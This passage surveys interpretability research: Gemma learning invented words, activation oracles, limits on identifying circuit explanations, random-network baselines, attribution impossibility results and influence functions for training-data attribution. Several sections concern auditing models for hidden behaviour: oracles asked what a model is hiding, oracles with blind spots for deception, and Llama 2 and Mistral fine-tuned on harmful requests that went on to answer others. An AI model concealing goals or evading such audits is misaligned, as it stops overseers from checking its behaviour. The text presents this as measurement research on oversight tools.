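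Some of Gemma's synonyms may partly reflect the words that the embeddings started from. The embedding for flattery started as a copy of the one for "single", and after training Gemma's synonyms for it were "unmatched", "unrivaled", "uncommon" and "unique". The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". But the synonyms also had some of the intended effect, since asking for a "precise" answer closed 48 per cent of the gap for short answers.

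Machine-only synonyms are almost the reverse of alien concepts, because the idea is familiar and only the word used for it is strange. Brevity, for example, is an ordinary idea, but its link with "lack" is unusual. People can quickly learn and use this link, even if they never discover why it exists. The link still matters for explanation, because someone who didn't know it would misunderstand "lack" in a model's account of itself by reading it in the ordinary English sense.

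Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were also ones that people had chosen and already understood. The earlier paper by Hewitt and colleagues includes a small attempt to teach people one of the model's own concepts. They had an older Gemma model rate its own answers out of five, and trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-rated answers. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 to answers requested as "extremely" this word, and 3.2 to answers requested as the opposite. People who read the results could see that Gemma tended to rate effusive answers highly and refusals poorly, which taught them something about the model's standards that English could already express.

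In the later experiments, one new word stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can understand that definition, but few could apply it by reading two answers side by side. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when it was given only a few examples. Gemma had evidently learned the distinction from another model. The researchers didn't test whether people could learn it too.

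### Models trained to read activations

Gemma could describe its new words without special training. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained specifically to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with a small number of additional trained weights. Researchers record the original model's activations on a text and insert them into the oracle's prompt at reserved positions, as though they were words. They can then ask a question in English, such as what the model is hiding. The answer concerns the model's whole state on that text, whereas an automated neuron description covers one neuron across many texts.

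Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles handled kinds of questions that were not in their training, and matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests, where the task is to uncover something researchers have hidden in a model. But Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, that current oracles are often vague and sometimes make things up. They improved the training in four ways, including feeding the oracle activations from more layers, which made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

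Bauer and colleagues also identify a problem with measuring accuracy, which they call text inversion. Suppose a model has read a poem about grief and the oracle reports that the model is representing grief. The oracle may have reconstructed the poem from the activations and then interpreted it. Its answer would be correct, but anyone could have given it by reading the prompt, and it would not show how the model had interpreted the text.

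Testing oracles on a secret word avoids this difficulty. Researchers train a model to encode a word that never appears in its output, and the oracle has to recover the word from the model's activations. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used this task to study four oracles, based on models with 8 to 27 billion weights. An oracle's answer comes with no indication of how far to trust it, so they compared five ways of estimating its confidence, with 6,000 samples for each method on each oracle. When an auditor could list the possible words beforehand, having the oracle score every candidate was clearly the best method. It gave the highest accuracy on all four oracles, and its confidence estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of any other method.

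That works well for someone who wants to know which of twenty known problems a model has. It doesn't help with a concept nobody has thought of, because that concept wouldn't be on the list. The oracle would still distribute its confidence among the wrong candidates and rank one of them first.

When an oracle doesn't mention a concept such as deception, it is also hard to tell whether the model isn't representing the concept or the oracle can't report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into the intended words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

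### Believing a description without being able to check it

People accept most of what they know about chemistry or medicine from others, so there is nothing wrong in principle with accepting an oracle's account of a model. A patient has good reason to believe a reliable doctor's diagnosis, but usually can't say which other symptoms would have changed the doctor's mind, or recognise the illness in somebody else. Similarly, an oracle's accuracy figures help readers decide whether to believe its answers, but don't measure whether those readers have understood anything about the model.

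The analogy with doctors also breaks down because an oracle's track record is harder to check. People can eventually compare a doctor's diagnoses with how patients fare, and other doctors can examine the same patient. Researchers can test an oracle only on questions whose answers they know, such as secret words they planted themselves. An oracle might be right about nearly all of those and still be unreliable about concepts for which people have no word. It has learned to answer in ordinary English, so it would probably offer the nearest familiar term, much as researchers did with the sentiment neuron, and that answer would read as smoothly as a correct one.

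People can check a description in some ways without first grasping the concept. The description should let them predict how the model will behave on new inputs, and what will happen if someone suppresses the activations it describes. Tigges and colleagues' replacement test showed that the best automated descriptions of neurons are useful but incomplete by such measures. In that test, however, a model guessed the activations from the descriptions, and a model might be able to use a description that means little to people, as with "lack".

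Researchers would have to test people to find out whether a description teaches them anything. They could give one group examples of a feature and another group the same examples with the oracle's description, then ask both to predict the feature on new cases, including misleading ones. If the second group did better, the description would have taught them something the examples alone did not. Neither the grandmaster study nor the word experiments made this comparison, because the grandmasters saw examples without a description, and the word experiments used descriptions but had no human learners.

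## Whether an explanation can be shown to be the right one

An explanation can predict every output correctly and still be wrong about the steps in between, as the rounding account is when the machine actually carries. To show that an explanation is right, researchers need evidence that fits it better than its rivals. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine its value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations, calling one identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

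### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that a computer could search them exhaustively for explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to include the logical steps the network takes and the neurons that carry them out. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and then exclude the case where both are. Another is to check whether only the left input is 1, check whether only the right input is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

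Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both:

- **Circuit first:** find a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, then work out what its neurons compute. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly. Each had on average about 536 consistent readings as logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations.
- **Algorithm first:** choose an algorithm, then look for neurons whose activations match its steps. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

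The algorithm-first test uses interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose a network adds 47 and 38, and someone thinks certain neurons hold the carried 1. They can replace those neurons' activations with the ones from a run on 42 + 31, where nothing is carried. If they are right, the answer should change from 85 to 75.

A single neuron can be read in different ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It can be read as computing OR if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", or AND if the threshold is 1.5. Both readings pass if the rest of the circuit is compatible with either.

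The median number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, it rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and preferring simpler circuits did not narrow the choice to one. Networks that had to learn several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four tasks.

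These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same search on a language model. But Méloux and colleagues examined a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Larger networks may spread one step of an algorithm over many neurons, so researchers often train a program to find a map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes success too easy if the map can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

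- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as texts do.
- Each layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Each layer can lead to any of the possible outputs, given suitable activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

This result is possible because a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's steps itself if the layer keeps everything about the input. The map can then set activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The match therefore comes from the map's computation and is not evidence of how the network computes.

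Allowing only linear maps, which in practice rotate the activation space, removes the problem. But this assumes that the network stores its variables as directions in that space, and there is evidence that some networks store some variables in other ways. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify the restriction. It may cause researchers to miss part of what a network does, but without it they may find algorithms that the network doesn't use.

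They demonstrated the danger on Pythia, a family of open language models. In one example of the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task. With linear maps, how well the algorithm matched a model tracked the model's performance on the task much more closely.

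But the flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data. A false match can therefore look perfect on familiar inputs and fail on new ones, so testing on new inputs is a useful safeguard even without a theory of how networks store information.

### Checks against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for those that would seem to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against chance.

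For neural networks, the test is easy to set up. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to copies with random weights, and then calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes that use the activations of BERT, an older language model, to guess whether a film review is positive. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they clearly beat probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Words carry information of their own, and some of it survives a pass through random layers, so finding it with a probe doesn't show that training taught the network anything. In another experiment, the test supported the original finding. Probes recovered the locations of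 places significantly better from a small Pythia model's last layers than from randomised layers, so the model does seem to have learned some geography.

Sparse autoencoders also need to be tested on randomised models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. They had a language model describe a sample of the features, then measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each feature. In the larger models, the scores were often similar for trained and random versions. The gap was wider in small models, which fits earlier results from Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model.

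A high score therefore shows that a description fits a feature, but not that the model learned the feature. The random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. So the autoencoders found something that training had produced, but the usual score didn't measure it.

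Another check is to repeat the analysis. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. A feature that appears in only one run could still be real, since each run might find a different part of a larger set. But researchers who ran the method only once would not know which features would reappear.

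### Scores that can't answer the question

Feature-attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average of the training data. Both satisfy two conditions that sound desirable. They are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. They are also linear, so if a model adds up a separate function of each part of the input, each part's score depends only on its own function.

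Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these conditions can make the scores useless for predicting how a small change in an input would affect the output. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, with an income of zero as the baseline. It outputs 0.7 for an applicant who earns £40,000 and 0.1 for someone who earns nothing. Completeness forces the score for income to be 0.6. The score is the same whether the output is still rising at £40,000 or peaked at a lower income and is now falling, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether earning slightly more would help.

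The theorem covers any yes-or-no question about how the output changes when one input changes within a chosen range. It has two main assumptions:

- The baseline includes values outside that range.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Any rule that answers the question from a complete and linear score then satisfies

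(lowest chance of a correct "yes") + (lowest chance of a correct "no") ≤ 1

where "lowest" means for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The result doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, and it concerns the worst case, so the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at showing whether to raise or lower an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods that use only inputs near the example, including LIME, could do better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

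These critics propose deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that approximate explanations can still produce scientific knowledge if researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them. These positions are compatible, since both require evidence beyond the score.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be all of faithful, stable and complete. For example, if a dataset lists height in both centimetres and inches, one network may rely on centimetres and an equally good one on inches. Using the same ranking for both networks must be wrong about one of them, unless the ranking leaves the two measurements unranked against each other.

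### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Researchers have disagreed about how small networks combine two reorderings of a list into one. If one reordering swaps the first two items and the next swaps the last two, the network has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as both. For lists of five items, there are 120 possible answers.

*A Toy Model of Universality* explained these networks in terms of matrices. Mathematicians can represent each reordering as a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one reordering after the other. On this account, the network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer.

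*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposed instead that the model works by elimination. Each neuron typically responds to one fact about the combined reordering, such as whether it moves item 2 to position 4. If it does, the neuron barely activates. Otherwise, the neuron activates and raises the scores of the answers that don't move item 2 there relative to the 24 that do. With enough neurons, the right answer ends up with the highest score.

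Wu and colleagues found that each account described a real property of the neurons but left out how the neurons work together. Their own account is easiest to picture for lists of four items, where each item is assigned a corner of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. Every reordering of the items then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto one another. The matrices describe these movements, and the neurons' weights come from the positions of the corners. Reorderings that send a corner to the same place have the same effect on a neuron, which is why its behaviour looked like elimination.

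This account also explained why, for five items, networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another, a pattern that had puzzled researchers. Wu and colleagues showed that the more common kind needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 100.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using compact proofs, and only their own explanation gave a useful guarantee for any network. Its guarantees for 100 networks trained on five items were mostly close to either 100 per cent or zero. They inspected the networks that had failed and found that many did not fit their explanation. In the 55 per cent of networks without such a mismatch, the guarantee averaged 92 per cent.

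The proofs revealed gaps that interventions had missed. The elimination account had passed a series of tests in which researchers altered the networks' internal workings. But when Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that could not have been using elimination, the results again seemed to support that account. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation predicts the same result.

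However, a failed proof doesn't strongly refute an explanation, because someone has to decide how to turn the informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic when they did this for the elimination account. Their proofs are strong evidence for the new explanation in about half the networks, but they don't show that the two earlier accounts, which were both partly right, were false.

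### Whether only one explanation can be right

One reply to these problems is that researchers can rule out many rivals with better interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Either neuron would be enough by itself, so three explanations fit the network's normal behaviour. Forcing one neuron to 1 while the input is 0 separates them:

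| | Normal output for inputs 0 and 1 | Input 0, *A* forced to 1 | Input 0, *B* forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only *A* matters" | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only *B* matters" | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both matter" | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

A preference for simple explanations would have excluded the right answer here and left the two wrong ones tied. The interventions worked because the network was simple enough for people to know which ones to try. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the remaining explanations, and finding them is an open problem.

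Another reply is that several explanations can be true together. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. An account of a network's circuits and an account of its abstract algorithm can both be correct, because they describe different levels. This removes some apparent conflicts, including much of the dispute about reorderings, but not the ones that Méloux and colleagues counted, because they held the level of description fixed. For example, the claims that a neuron computes OR and that it computes AND conflict at the same level.

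Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the model's own computation is nevertheless unique. On any input, every neuron has one definite activation, and explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation to match these activations layer by layer. The neuron that can be read as OR or AND has an activation equal to the sum of its two inputs, which nobody could dispute. The ambiguity appears only when people replace the numbers with a yes-or-no concept.

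That is a good answer to the worry that there is no fact about what a network does. It helps people less if they want an explanation they can understand, because they have to replace most of the numbers with concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that even someone who believes there is a single true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. When several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

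How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Anyone who only wants to predict the two-neuron network's normal output can use any of the three explanations. An engineer who wants to stop the network from outputting 1 needs the right one, because *B* will still make the output 1 if they switch off only *A*. Researchers have seen this in language models, where deleting a seemingly important component sometimes changed little because other components compensated.

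## What influence functions compute, and how accurately

Another way to explain a model's output is to identify the training examples responsible for it. This is called training-data attribution, and it does not require naming any feature or circuit. It scores each training example, usually by estimating how the output would differ if the example had not been in the training data. In principle, anyone can check a score by removing the example and retraining the model, whereas conflicting accounts of a circuit can pass the same tests. But checking every example in a set of a million would take a million training runs, so researchers want estimates that need no retraining.

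The best-known estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single data point affects a result. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

### Deriving the formula

Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss on the *n* training examples. Let θ be the list of parameters, *L*(*z*, θ) the loss on an example *z*, and *R*(θ) the average loss, in which each example has weight 1/*n*. Deleting an example is an abrupt change, so the derivation starts by giving *z* a small extra weight ε instead.

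1. With the extra weight, the best parameters are the ones that minimise *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the original weight of *z* and so deletes it.
2. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇*R*(θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0, where ∇ stands for the slope.
3. Suppose the extra weight moves the best parameters by a small amount Δ. The slope of *R* was zero before the move, and afterwards it is roughly *H*Δ, where *H* is the curvature of *R*. The slope of the loss on *z* hardly changes. This gives *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*) ≈ 0.
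4. Solving for the move gives Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
5. The loss on a test example changes by about its own slope times the move, ∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of *z* on the test loss:

−∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

In words, the parts of the formula are:

- **∇*L*(*z*)**, the gradient, is a list with one number for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss on *z* rises as that parameter increases. Examples that the model handles badly tend to have large gradients, so they tend to have more influence.
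- ***H***, the Hessian, is a table that describes how sharply *R* curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature. Where *R* curves sharply, the other examples hold the parameters in place and *z* can barely move them. Where *R* is nearly flat, *z* can move them a long way.
- **∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ** is the gradient for the test example, laid on its side so that it can multiply the rest. It converts the movement of the parameters into a rise or fall in the test loss.

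A positive result means extra weight on *z* would raise the test loss, so *z* is harmful for that test example; a negative result means it is helpful. Multiplying the result by −1/*n* estimates how much deleting *z* would change the test loss.

The curvature substantially changes the scores. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and tested it on a 7. Every training image of a 7 appeared to help when they left out *H*, but many turned out to be harmful when they included it.

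The Hessian is also the part that takes the most computation. For a model with a million parameters it has a trillion entries, so researchers compute its effect without building it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. LiSSA refines an estimate through repeated small corrections, often thousands. EK-FAC handles each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices.

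### An example with three numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number *z* is ½(*z* − θ)², so the total loss is lowest when θ is 3.

At θ = 3, the gradient for the number 6 is θ − 6 = −3, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. Extra weight on 6 therefore moves the estimate at a rate of −(−3)/1 = 3. Deleting 6 means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that the estimate will fall from 3 to 2. It actually falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

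The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change, because it uses the curvature from before the deletion. Each number supplies a third of that curvature, so two-thirds remains once 6 is removed. Dividing the pull of 1 by this remaining curvature gives the correct change, 1.5. For the mean of *n* numbers, the formula always gives (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so the error is a third with three numbers but only 0.1 per cent with a thousand.

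Predicting a test loss involves another approximation. If the test value is 2, the loss is ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the influence of 6 is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3. This correctly marks 6 as harmful. But the formula also predicts that deleting 6 would lower the loss by 1, to −0.5, and a squared error can't be negative. The true new loss is 0.125. The formula treats the loss as a straight line, but the loss levels off as the estimate gets closer to 2.

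### Which assumptions fail in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the change is small. With the three numbers, only the last assumption caused a problem.

Deep networks have many sets of parameters that fit the training data about equally well, and the random starting point helps determine which one training finds. Retraining from scratch without an example may therefore produce quite different parameters for reasons unrelated to that example. The curvature may also be zero or negative in some directions, so that *H* has no inverse or a misleading one. Researchers usually replace *H* with a related table, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Adding λ, known as damping, stabilises the calculation but shrinks the predicted changes. With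 λ = 1, the formula would predict that deleting 6 moves the mean from 3 to 2.5.

Engineers also tend to stop training before the network reaches a minimum. Suppose someone estimates the mean by starting at 0 and taking one step of half the slope, which brings the estimate to 1.5. The gradient for 6 is −4.5 there, so the formula predicts that deleting 6 would move the estimate to 0. Taking the same step without 6, with the weights of the other numbers unchanged, gives 0.5.

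The assumption of a small change looks safer, since one example among 60,000 has very little weight. It becomes a problem when researchers estimate the effect of deleting a large part of the data.

The formula also requires a smooth loss, but a ReLU has a sharp corner where the curvature is undefined. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier whose loss has such a corner. It greatly overestimated the effects of deleting training examples, but after they rounded off the corner in the calculation, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real effects.

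### The dispute over fragility

Koh and Liang checked the formula by leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one training example, retraining the model, and comparing the change in test loss with the prediction. The predictions matched closely for a model whose loss has a single minimum, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 across the 100 examples with the most predicted influence.

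That result was encouraging, but the test was favourable to the method. The published comparison used one misclassified test image, although Koh and Liang say the pattern held more broadly for the simpler model. They also restarted training from the finished network's parameters, which tends to keep the new network close to the old one.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, first released in 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported much worse results. They found that accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and the choice of test example. Accuracy also improved with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They concluded that influence estimates in deep networks are often wrong.

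Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, suspected the checking procedure instead. They repeated one of the experiments on a dataset of 150 flowers, training each network 50 times, and found that width and depth had no significant effect. They also objected to the usual measure of agreement, Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted and actual changes. It was about 0.85 in two of their experiments, although the predictions were accurate in one and poor in the other. When they resumed training a network on handwritten digits after a deletion, its test loss fluctuated, which suggested that the network had left its original minimum.

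These are good reasons to distrust some of the earlier checks, but they provide little evidence that the formula works. Failing to find a significant effect of size in tiny networks doesn't show that size has no effect. On the handwritten digits, Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for their smallest network, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. They concluded that the formula's fragility remains unclear.

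### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found a way to reconcile many of these results. They split the disagreement between the formula and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula describes changes near the trained network.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their current values.
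- Retraining to a minimum gives an unfinished network extra training, which changes it whether or not anyone deletes an example.
- The formula replaces curves with straight lines.
- Researchers can only approximate the inverse Hessian.

The last two are errors in the calculation, and they were small in every task. Most of the disagreement came from the other three, which change the question. Bae and colleagues wrote down the question that the formula does answer. Starting from a trained network with parameters θˢ, it asks which parameters minimise

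average *D*(new prediction, old prediction) − ε*L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

*D* measures how far the network's predictions on the training data have moved from their current values. The middle term rewards a higher loss on *z*, and the last penalises any movement of the parameters. Together, they describe how the network would change if it had to get worse at *z* while otherwise staying much as it is. This response is called the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.

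To test this, they deleted 20 random examples one at a time from a set of handwritten digits and compared the formula's predictions with three kinds of actual change. The table gives ordinary (Pearson) correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
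| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, chance can easily produce correlations of 0.3 or 0.4, positive or negative, so individual figures in the two retraining columns mean little. The contrast with the PBRF column is still very clear, though it is weaker for the order of the changes, where the PBRF correlation was 0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 for ResNet-20.

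Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. When retraining mainly trains an unfinished network further, they consider the formula more useful than retraining. But whether a model would have given an answer without ever having seen a certain document is a question about retraining, and a good match with the PBRF doesn't settle it.

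The revised question has nevertheless become a standard one. Barez and colleagues say that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and present the PBRF as a remedy. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF for language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, judges accuracy against the PBRF instead of retraining, so a method can match that reference perfectly and still mispredict what retraining would do.

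### Poor results in language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the formula on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

In one test by Li and colleagues, models fine-tuned on 20 harmful requests with answers and 230 harmless ones went on to answer other harmful requests. The researchers used each method to find the training example with the most influence on such an answer. The best influence method selected a harmful example 7.3 per cent of the time for Llama 2 and 21.2 per cent for Mistral, compared with 8 per cent expected by chance. A much simpler method, which selects the training example whose activations most resemble those for the answer, succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time. Influence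 methods did well on a set of arithmetic problems, where they found an example of the same type at least 94 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues suggest several causes. With LoRA, most directions have almost no curvature, so the damping outweighs the Hessian and the formula does little more than compare gradients. It is also hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. Their most basic objection is that parameter changes don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data.

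This objection is weaker than it looks, because the formula accounts for the direction of the parameter change as well as its size. It multiplies the change by the gradient for the test example, so two changes of equal size in different directions can have very different predicted effects.

The test also relied on the assumption that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the output, which need not be true. Koh and Liang found that some of the most helpful training images for recognising a certain fish were photographs of dogs. A method that looks for similar examples will do well on a test that scores similarity. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples that each method selected, and on two of their three benchmarks the examples chosen by similarity produced better models. So the poor results can't all be due to the scoring, although none of these tests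 measured the effect of deleting the chosen examples.

### How researchers score accuracy

Because leave-one-out retraining takes a lot of computation, researchers have often used indirect tests. Koh and Liang, for example, gave 10 per cent of a set of emails the wrong spam label. Checking the emails in order of influence found the mistakes faster than checking them at random or in order of loss. Such a test shows that a method is useful, but Bae and colleagues point out that it does little to show how to improve the estimates.

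Deleting a single training example also has such a small effect that randomness in training can hide it. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this for all 385,000 pairs of training and test images in two small datasets. They trained each network repeatedly from different random starting points, with and without each training image, and tested whether the image had a consistent effect. The average *p*-value was 0.331 for handwritten digits and 0.692 for photographs, both above the usual threshold of 0.05 for a reliable effect.

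When every training run began from the same starting point and only the order of the data varied, results on the digits were much steadier, with an average of 0.025. Under the same conditions, the average was 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger and more complex network. No method that Nguyen and colleagues tested gave average scores that correlated with the average effect of retraining. They did find some pairs with a consistent effect, and they recommend trusting attribution only for pairs like these.

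Most recent work deletes many examples at once, which produces larger effects. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Delete a random part of the training data, such as 1 per cent, then retrain and record the test loss.
2. Predict the change in the loss by adding up the estimated effects of the deleted examples.
3. Repeat this for many random subsets, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

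A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and random guessing scores about 0. Since the score depends only on order, a method can do well even if its predicted changes are ten times too large.

Random subsets can also miss the important influence that several documents have together. Suppose five documents in a training set each contain a certain fact, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it, so deleting one changes nothing. A random 1 per cent of the data includes all five only about once in ten billion tries, so a method could have an excellent LDS and still fail to predict the effect of deleting all five.

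### Following the whole training run

The noise comes from comparing networks that differ in more than their data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids it by fixing the random starting point and the order of the training examples, so that the same data always produces the same model. We can then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data, a question that in principle has an exact answer.

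Their method also doesn't require training to reach a minimum. It works backwards through the training run to calculate how a slight change in each example's weight at each step would have affected the final output. In the earlier single-step case, this gives the exact answer, 0.5, whereas the usual formula gave 0. After a second step, the method predicts 1.0 but the true value is 0.83, because the effect is no longer exactly proportional to the weight of 6.

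When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1 per cent subsets of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation (LDS) of 0.96 with the actual results, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap arises because the older methods are designed to predict the average over many training runs rather than the result of a single run. MAGIC's scores fell when the researchers deleted as much as 20 per cent of the data, because it treats the effect of deletion as linear.

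Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. At that rate, explaining one answer from a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $300 million to $500 million. For a single output in the image test, MAGIC was still 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK and EK-FAC, two leading approximate methods. But their running time stays roughly constant as the number of outputs grows, while MAGIC's rises in proportion.

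Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to measure influence on many outputs. One backward pass can measure each training example's influence on a weighted mixture of outputs. Their algorithms choose a limited number of mixtures and use them to estimate the scores for each output separately. The researchers report better results than other computationally practical approximations on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

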